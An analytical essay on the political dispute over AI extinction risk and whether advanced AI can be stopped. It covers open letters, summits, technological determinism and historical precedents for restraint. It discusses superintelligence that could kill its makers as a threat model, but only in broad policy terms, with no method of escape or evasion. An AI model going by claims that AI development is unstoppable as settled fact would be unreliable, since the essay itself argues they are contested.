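# Is AI inevitable, and should it be feared? The political debate over extinction risk

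## What the dispute is about and how it reached politics

The political dispute over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether it could kill everyone and whether anyone can still decide against building it. Some politicians, executives and commentators maintain that AI is coming whatever anyone does and that the public need not fear it. Others, including many leading AI researchers, maintain that AI could cause human extinction and that building it is a choice that governments can still shape.

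JD Vance, the US vice president, came close to the first view when he told world leaders at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He took an AI future for granted and treated worry as a handicap in the contest for it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces the best-known form of the opposing view, a single sentence that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither quotation covers the whole position behind it. Vance did not say that AI could not be stopped, and the signatories did not ask anyone to stop building it.

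By late 2026 senior politicians were taking sides in public. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reported in September that President Donald Trump had called the warnings a "HOAX", while Senator Jon Ossoff wanted an AI treaty. The same month, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quoted Vance as saying "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything". In December Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that the possibility of extinction worried him, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

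Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. A war or an engineered pandemic that most people survived would be a lesser catastrophe, and a person can think such events likely but extinction very unlikely. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

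Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, and even people who campaign against it define it differently. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a ban, because a system might meet the second definition well before the first.

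The inevitability claim, finally, is the claim that someone will build advanced AI whatever any person, company or government decides.

### Four claims that public debate runs together

The claim that AI is inevitable is stronger than a forecast that it will be built. An economist may predict that a government will not raise fuel tax next year while believing that it could. Likewise, someone can expect companies to build superintelligence because nobody in power will choose to prevent it, and still believe that prevention is possible. In public argument, people tend to move from the forecast to the stronger claim and then to advice, so they present four separate claims as one: somebody will build AI, nobody can stop it, nobody should try, and nobody should be afraid.

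Speakers often leave out the premises needed to get from one of these claims to the next. Even if nobody can stop AI for good, trying might delay it or change what kind of AI companies build, so the advice not to try also requires some reason to think that failed attempts are useless or harmful. A deadly technology that nobody could stop would surely give people more reason for fear than one they could switch off. The advice not to be afraid can mean either that the danger is small or that fear does no good even if the danger is large. Evidence about AI systems is relevant to the first of these meanings but has almost no bearing on the second.

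People have long combined these claims in different ways, as the debate around one magazine article shows. Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might end the human species. His main reason was that, unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine could copy itself, and a small group might set one loose without a large facility or rare materials. He thought that computers would probably be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. Yet he did not think the outcome was settled. He described a society moving ahead with "no plan, no control, no brakes", asked whether it had gone too far to change course, and answered "I don't believe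 so". He expected these machines to be built if nothing changed, but he feared them and wanted people to try to stop them.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose conversation had first alarmed Joy in 1998, published a reply six months after Joy's article. It is the plainest early case of someone considering a technology both unstoppable and dangerous. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called the dangers real and took some credit for bringing them to Joy's attention. But he considered nanotechnology "the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization", pursued through countless separate projects with no centre that anyone could close. He also stated the missing premise about failed attempts, arguing that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He still favoured regulatory oversight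 and what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. His example was nanotechnology, not AI, though his dispute with Joy also covered intelligent robots.

Joy's article also cites people with darker views than Kurzweil's. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared humans facing superior robots to the South American marsupials that died out after northern mammals crossed the Panama isthmus. He thought governments might tax the robot industries and keep people comfortable for a long time, but he expected robots to replace us eventually. The writer George Dyson suspected that nature was "on the side of the machines".

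Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about Kurzweil's vision of humans merging with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He had said elsewhere that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. His reassurance depended on people's ability to adapt and on his liking the outcome, not on whether governments could stop the technology.

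One can also reject both the alarm and the inevitability. The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors did so in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023), published the day the one-sentence statement of 2023 came out. They doubted that preventing extinction from AI belonged among global priorities, though they did not deny that some future system might wipe out humanity. They argued that people misusing AI would do serious harm much sooner, and that runaway AI probably required a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. They also thought the future of AI "fundamentally within our collective control", perhaps more so than pandemics or climate change, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating godlike systems.

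In his Paris speech, Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) records. On the plain reading, he combined the views in another way, holding that AI could be stopped and that, for this reason, nobody should stop it. He may have meant only that rules could kill the industry in the countries that adopt them while others went ahead, but that argument would concern rivals rather than the nature of the technology.

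### From a magazine article to heads of government

Markoff (2000) reported on Joy's article as the April issue of *Wired* went on sale, and presented Joy as an "unlikely prophet" who had broken with a habitually optimistic industry. Joy called for relinquishment, meaning limits on developing technologies he considered too dangerous and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as models, but admitted that checking compliance would be harder because companies, not military laboratories, were doing the work. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

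He signed alone, then approached other scientists. He proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the matter alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, arms control meetings that began in 1957. For most of the next two decades, the subject stayed with specialists, who wrote books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter that brought the subject to a mass audience, cites both books in its notes. The institute published it on 22 March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not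 arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, subject to independent audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists the best-known early signatories: the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the company Stability AI, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and raised questions about propaganda and lost jobs, but they did not explicitly mention extinction. They directly denied the inevitability claim, writing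 that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, including human cloning, and could do so again, but no such pause followed.

Ten weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, released the Statement on AI Risk. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. The press release also lists Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, professors at Chinese universities, and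 Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

The statement achieved this breadth by ranking a problem without proposing a remedy, so a chief executive could sign it and go on training models. Lazar and two colleagues wrote that industry leaders who really believed their next systems might wipe everyone out should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to national governments. This objection is strong against anyone who thought the danger was immediate, but weaker against signatories who thought it was some years off, as the three critics themselves suspected most did.

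By then, the subject had reached heads of government. Lazar and his co-authors noted that 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk and that a White House strategy document mentioned it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. South Korea co-hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both summits focused on safety, as Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, noted when he welcomed what followed.

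The AI Action Summit followed in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted more than 1,000 participants, and the main themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and wide access, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity". Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that he ranked AI with the steam engine and promised to cut red tape. He also said that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) includes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* but many retellings of the speech omit.

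More than 60 nations signed a joint statement in Paris, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The statement's pledges included making AI more accessible, so a government could have declined to sign for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. The summit's programme is better evidence of a turn away from safety than the missing US signature. Macron had promoted an optimistic agenda of his own, so Vance was not solely responsible for that turn.

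On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute answered with a more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic displacement, lost liberties and national security.

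The signatories included people much further removed from computing than those of 2023. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, who had each signed at least one of the earlier texts, signed again. They were joined by the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; evangelical leaders; a papal adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The signatories Hardin lists include none of the three company heads who signed the Statement on AI Risk. A later count by the Future of Life Institute puts the total at 134,015.

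The pause letter had asked for six months, but the new statement set no date. Hardin quotes Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading fits the condition about scientific consensus but fits the one about public support less well, since the statement would still forbid a safe superintelligence that most people did not want. The signatories did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how the public would give its consent.

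## The argument that AI cannot be stopped

Kurzweil thought that nobody could shut down nanotechnology because too many separate projects were working towards it. People now make much the same case about AI. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. The knowledge needed to build advanced AI is already public.
2. The rewards for building it are enormous.
3. Many independent actors can build it.
4. No authority covers all of them.
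5. So someone will build it, whatever anyone else decides.

People usually assert these claims one at a time, and some who assert a premise do not accept the conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with a "throng of scuffling prospectors" reaching in at once, and he sees "no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems". But he wants societies to slow down the most dangerous research. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the rewards in a 2024 essay as "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses that essay.

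Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, comes closer to the conclusion that AI cannot be stopped. In February 2025 he told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that once computing is cheap enough, "any PhD student can experiment on what they can access", so a breakthrough is unlikely to come long after it becomes affordable.

### Theories of unstoppable technology

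The premises draw on technological determinism, an older view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill gives you one with industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits an article by the economist Robert Heilbroner with renewing the debate that Marx began.

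Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, asked whether technologies arrive in a fixed order, and whether a given technology brings a given kind of society with it. He thought there was a fixed order, for three reasons. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500). And scientists can often predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He attributed the order to limits on what a society knows and what its industries can make. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder.

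The claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order is much weaker than the claim that they are inevitable. Nuclear power could not have come before electricity, but that does not mean a society with electricity must develop nuclear power. Heilbroner applied the fixed order only to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". He called his view of technology's social effects soft determinism. He thought a computer society would need technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether capitalists or commissars would run it.

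In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner rejected "naive technological determinism", the view that technology develops purely from within and then moulds society to fit. He also rejected the opposite view, that only the social circumstances around a technology matter. In the opening essay of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he considered determinism too sweeping and too passive, and accused modern societies of sleepwalking through choices that were theirs to make, according to *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, a set of teaching notes on the essay. The notes give a 1997 editorial, "Ban Cloning? Not a Chance", as an example of determinist thinking, though the signatories of the pause letter later cited human cloning as evidence that a technology can be stopped.

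By the time Dafoe began his doctorate, the critics of determinism had largely won. He recalls his department at Cornell telling him that it was a straw man no serious scholar defended. Historians who closely studied inventors and their decisions found choices and dead ends, while scholars who looked at whole centuries found trends that nobody seemed to have chosen. Dafoe thought both groups were right at their own scale. In his thesis and a 2015 article, he proposed a mechanism called military–economic adaptationism to connect their findings.

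When a new technology appears, each group is free to adopt it or ignore it. If one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war, its neighbours must copy it or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, every surviving group uses the technology, and in hindsight technology seems to have followed a path of its own. Few of these contests end in fighting, because people foresee the pressure and adapt early, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. An opponent of determinism once remarked that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

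His main example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill disappeared. This lasted roughly two centuries, until Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships in 1853, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After some 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

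The example supports the mechanism, but it is poor evidence that delay is futile, since a government that put off a dangerous technology for two hundred years would have done very well. Japan was also an island, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out, so it could hold out longer than a country on the open steppe. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though he still sees fear of falling behind an adversary as a strong force in politics.

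The mechanism is also hard to apply to superintelligence. Competition spreads technologies that make their adopters stronger, and an AI that killed its makers would not do that, though they might build it mistakenly believing it would. Dafoe allows for such cases. His thesis placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a civilisation can outcompete its rivals and still be unable to sustain itself.

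Bostrom's version of the argument does not depend on competition. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If they neglect one line of research, he suggests, progress elsewhere will eventually make it so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds.

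Because the conjecture is about capabilities and not particular machines, some of the usual counterexamples do not refute it. *Technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post against determinism, cites the water mill, which the ancient world never fully developed, and Betamax, the failed video format. But medieval Europe had many water mills, and people taped television on VHS instead. In both cases people got the capability, though its date or design was not fixed in advance.

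Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult for any amount of work to produce, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued. A lasting ban on superintelligence alone would be an exception of the second kind, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming what they need to prove. Bostrom also notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This is less reassuring for superintelligence than for bombs, which can be stored unused, because developers have to run an AI system to train and test it.

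### Testing the premises

Much knowledge about AI is public, but training frontier models also takes chips, electricity and money. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce their errors. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the main insights about this method came long before they had much effect, because computing first had to become cheap enough. Nobody has published a method for building superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether present methods will lead to it.

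Bostrom imagines a world in which knowing how to make a nuclear bomb is enough to make one, because anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have spent their time working out the reason. Eventually the authorities would have had to confiscate materials as common as window glass. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

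Frontier AI is much more like the real atomic bomb, which needed scarce materials, than the imaginary one, which didn't. It also differs from the self-copying machines that Joy thought a small group might make. Scarce materials limited how many countries could build the bomb, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from testing one four years after the United States did. Bostrom thinks the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without their spies.

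Pérez-Urbina reports that worldwide funding for AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that the Trump administration backed a $500 billion investment led by OpenAI. But investors respond to expected profit, which governments influence. A company that could not legally sell an AI system, or that had to pay for the harm the system caused, would expect to earn less from building it.

The premise about rewards is also weaker if superintelligence could cause extinction, because builders would gain nothing if it killed them. The claim that the rewards make superintelligence inevitable therefore depends on builders believing it is safe enough, whether or not it is. That is realistic, since one well-funded builder who is more optimistic than the others would be enough. But strong evidence of danger could change builders' minds, and so change the outcome.

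Many people can train a small AI model, but far fewer can train a frontier model. In the figures that Pérez-Urbina used to identify the leading companies in early 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together held 86% of the market for generative AI models. Market share is only a rough guide to who could train a frontier model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's launch of its R1 model that year showed that not all capable developers are American. Still, a regulator could list the companies involved by name, and many of them buy chips from the same supplier, Nvidia.

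The step from "no authority covers them all" to "nobody can stop it" is a logical error. The premise implies that no single actor can stop AI, but the conclusion requires that all actors together cannot. Similarly, no shareholder with 1% of a company can dismiss its board, but the shareholders can do it together. Actors would need to agree to stop AI, and rivalry between states or companies may make agreement very hard to reach. That would be a reason to think a halt unlikely, but this is a forecast and could change.

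Bostrom calls the present lack of global governance a "default condition", one that the world could leave. Leaving it might have serious drawbacks. For technologies that let any individual cause mass destruction, he considers constant surveillance of everybody, and he says that his paper leaves out most of the drawbacks. So a person can believe that humanity is able to stop a technology and still decide against stopping it because the drawbacks are too great.

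In practice, the word "will" tends to mean "will eventually", and there is simple arithmetic behind that. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone builds superintelligence, the chance that nobody has built it after *n* years is 0.98^*n*, or 82% after ten years, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred. As long as the yearly chance stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however low, the chance that nobody has built it approaches zero.

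By the same arithmetic, if policy could cut the yearly chance of someone building superintelligence to 0.5%, the odds of getting through a century without it would rise to 61%. If the chance began at 2% and halved every decade, because institutions got better at preventing it, the odds that nobody would ever build it would be about two in three. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But superintelligence is certain to be built eventually only if the yearly chance does not keep shrinking, which depends partly on what governments do.

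Even if advanced AI were certain to be developed eventually, that would not mean it had to be developed now and in the current way. Bostrom argues that even if people were bound to develop every possible technology, the timing and order would still matter. Protective technologies should ideally come before the destructive ones they guard against, and an invention that came later might arrive in a world better able to handle it.

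Dafoe sympathises with efforts to steer technology but doubts that people can do it well. He says somebody could have invented the seat belt before the car, and work on AI safety rests on a similar hope. But steering technology requires people to identify two paths that would both work and predict where each one leads, and he thinks they are bad at both tasks. His doubts count more against redirecting AI research than against slowing it down, because slowing it down does not require anyone to foresee a better alternative.

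### Cheaper training and open weights

A defender of the inevitability claim could accept most of this but argue that the barriers are temporary. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. Joy's small group might then be able to afford it, and a rule that applied only to the largest data centres would not cover it. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper or more compact process would remove one of the main obstacles to making a bomb. In AI, ordinary commercial competition is constantly reducing a similar obstacle, the cost of training.

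Open-weight models make AI even harder to stop. Their developers publish the trained parameters, as Meta did with its Llama series, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and train them further. Whoever downloads one gets the product of an expensive training run without paying for it, and no government can recall the copies. A ban would also have to hold everywhere and indefinitely, because a single successful builder would be enough to defeat it.

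This argument makes a permanent ban that nobody evades look very hard to maintain, but it is less convincing against delay. Publishing a model's weights spreads an existing model and saves newcomers a lot of work, but someone still has to train the next, more capable one. Falling costs let small groups do what large companies could do some years earlier, but nobody knows whether that will ever be enough to build superintelligence.

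The fall in computing costs also depends on human choices. Chipmakers and AI companies fund the research behind it because they expect to sell the results, so a halt to frontier AI development would probably slow the fall. Dafoe argues that breakthroughs are unlikely to come long after computing makes them affordable, but he takes the cheap computing as given.

### Inevitability and utopia in executives' writing

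A study by Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offers some evidence of how the people who run and fund AI companies write about whether AI can be stopped. It covers more than that claim, because he was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best means of solving social problems.

He began with 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the five leading generative AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He searched for their opinion pieces, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017, and found 32, none of them by Musk. He kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most, and most often, on the subject: Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla,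 Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

Pérez-Urbina then coded the 14 texts sentence by sentence, marking claims that expressed or contradicted the doctrine and how the writers dealt with worries about AI. He gave the more central codes double weight, adjusted for length, and subtracted the total against the doctrine from the total in favour.

The two most common ideas were that technology will create a better or even utopian world, and that it is the essential, primary or inevitable driver of progress. Ten of the 14 texts contained both. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged risks but then justified them, played them down or offered a technical fix. The remaining text, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no concerns. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

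The study gave the same code to writers who called progress inevitable and writers who merely called technology its main cause, so the count of ten does not show how many of the texts describe progress as inevitable, let alone claim that nobody can stop AI. Judging whether a sentence is utopian also takes some interpretation, and the paper has a single author. Among the executives' texts, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Suleyman's *Containment for AI* were full of hope about the future, but both contradicted the idea that technology drives progress by itself and proposed remedies that were not mainly technical.

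Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* is Pérez-Urbina's main example of the two ideas combined. Altman describes human history as thousands of years of accumulating discovery that led people to "melt sand", turn it into computer chips and produce AI. Pérez-Urbina reads this as presenting AI first as the natural culmination of progress and then as the source of prosperity for everyone. The two ideas are more persuasive together than apart. Readers told only that AI was inevitable might be frightened, while those told only of its benefits might ask whether they were worth the risk. Someone who accepts both ideas has little reason to fear AI and no decision to make about whether to build it. Altman does hedge, writing that AI "may turn out to be" the most consequential fact in history, and nothing in the passage rules out stopping.

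### Predictions that help to come true

Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a prediction about what people will do can affect the outcome, because people may hear it and act on it. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate, is a well-known example. The forecast partly caused the trend it described, because chipmakers and their suppliers treated it as a timetable and spent heavily to keep up with it. Yet Dafoe mentions the trend as one of those astonishingly regular ones that seem to run by themselves.

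The inevitability claim could work in a similar way. Imagine a hundred legislators who would all like to restrict superintelligence, but who will each put effort into a bill only if at least fifty others seem likely to do the same. The bill passes if they expect one another to try, but if they have all heard that nothing can stop AI, none of them tries and the bill fails, even though their wishes and the technology are the same.

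Other people's decisions would also make AI harder to stop. An engineer who believes that the work will go ahead regardless has less reason to turn down a job doing it. Investors who expect AI to be used everywhere pay for data centres, and once these are built, their owners need to earn the money back. Historians of technology call this momentum, meaning that a system people have already paid for is hard to abandon. American cities built around the car are an example.

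*Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) treats determinist beliefs as a barrier to democratic control of technology. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that common stories about AI "shape the space for negotiating technology", including the rules that people consider possible. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued on a Carnegie Council podcast that AI reflects deliberate human decisions and does not simply happen to us.

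All this is plausible, but it is based mostly on reasoning about how such beliefs should affect people, not on measurements of their effects. Pérez-Urbina expressly declined to claim anything about how the executives' words affected their readers. Records of legislators discussing AI, such as US Senate hearings, are a better place to look for an effect.

A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, as Joy hoped his would. That depends on whether they believe they can still do something about it.

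Dafoe has responded to the complaint that talk of inevitability takes away citizens' power to choose. He told 80,000 Hours that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what they are up against, or they will spend their effort where it meets equal resistance from the system. He is right that false hope can waste effort. But false resignation also does harm, which is harder to notice because people who never try do not find out whether they would have succeeded. If someone does build superintelligence, those who called it inevitable will probably feel vindicated. Its arrival would not prove them right, though, because it would also be expected if superintelligence had been preventable and too few people had believed so.

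## Technologies that were held back

Several researchers have searched history for technologies that people knew how to pursue and had strong reasons to want, but left alone for a long time. Any such case would show that a technology can be held back, and the researchers mainly wanted to find out whether AI could be.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, began the most selective collection of such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held off because it would harm other people. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones for close study. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three they investigated: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that test vaccines by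 deliberately infecting volunteers. It marks eleven more as plausible but unexamined.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gave a looser list of valuable technologies that Grace guesses were slowed drastically by worries about safety or ethics. One entry is strep A vaccines. The US banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has the largest collection, with about 160 candidates, but warns that many need much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay, *Paths Untaken* (2022), points out that many people at the time thought such technologies were inevitable.

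All of these researchers were looking for cases of restraint, so their lists can disprove the claim that it never happens but cannot show how often it does. To measure how often, someone would have to list the technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous in, say, 1950 and follow all of them, including those that people went on to build.

Missing records make it even harder to count the technologies that were held back. A weapon that a ministry declined to fund may survive only as a memo in a closed archive, and later readers may assume it would never have worked. Missing records can also hide violations, because a government that breaks a ban tries to leave no trace. Motives are also hard to establish. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900 and then nearly vanished. Poor batteries explain this at least as well as drivers' belief that petrol engines were more manly.

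The strength of the temptation is also uncertain. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) considers it unclear who could have collected the money in any of the three cases, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt them. An AI company can charge its customers, but a company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited.

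### Pauses and taboos in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. They wanted the technique for research, and by 1974 some expected bacteria to manufacture insulin. But the bacterium they usually used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to the public.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'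 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 graded experiments by danger. The riskiest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, and some required bacteria weakened so that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The moratorium had relied on trust, but the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money, because it paid for most of this research. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

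Self-policing came under strain once researchers were competing to make a product. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of the two inventors, cofounded the company Genentech in 1976. Early the next year, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread.

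By then scientists were losing their fear of the technique. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that the NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978 and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", as quoted in Distillations magazine.

The organisers had made agreement easier by keeping the agenda narrow. David Baltimore told the opening session at Asilomar to leave out military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. Blue and Hogan (2024) complain that the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, copied this model's faults, including an invitation-only conference. The main limitation of Asilomar as a precedent for pausing AI, though, is that the biologists gave up so little. They expected to resume their experiments within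 a year or so, and most did. Asilomar is therefore a fair precedent for a six-month pause but a poor one for a prohibition.

The taboo on cloning humans has lasted much longer. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. A few fertility doctors and one religious sect then said they would clone people, but nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. No international inspectors look for it, so restraint depends on national laws, the licensing of clinics and doctors' fear of disgrace.

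Grace thinks that cloning and genetically altering people would have made countries more competitive, and finds it notable that they avoided both without any explicit agreement. The competitive advantage seems doubtful for cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up. Few people stood to make money from cloning either.

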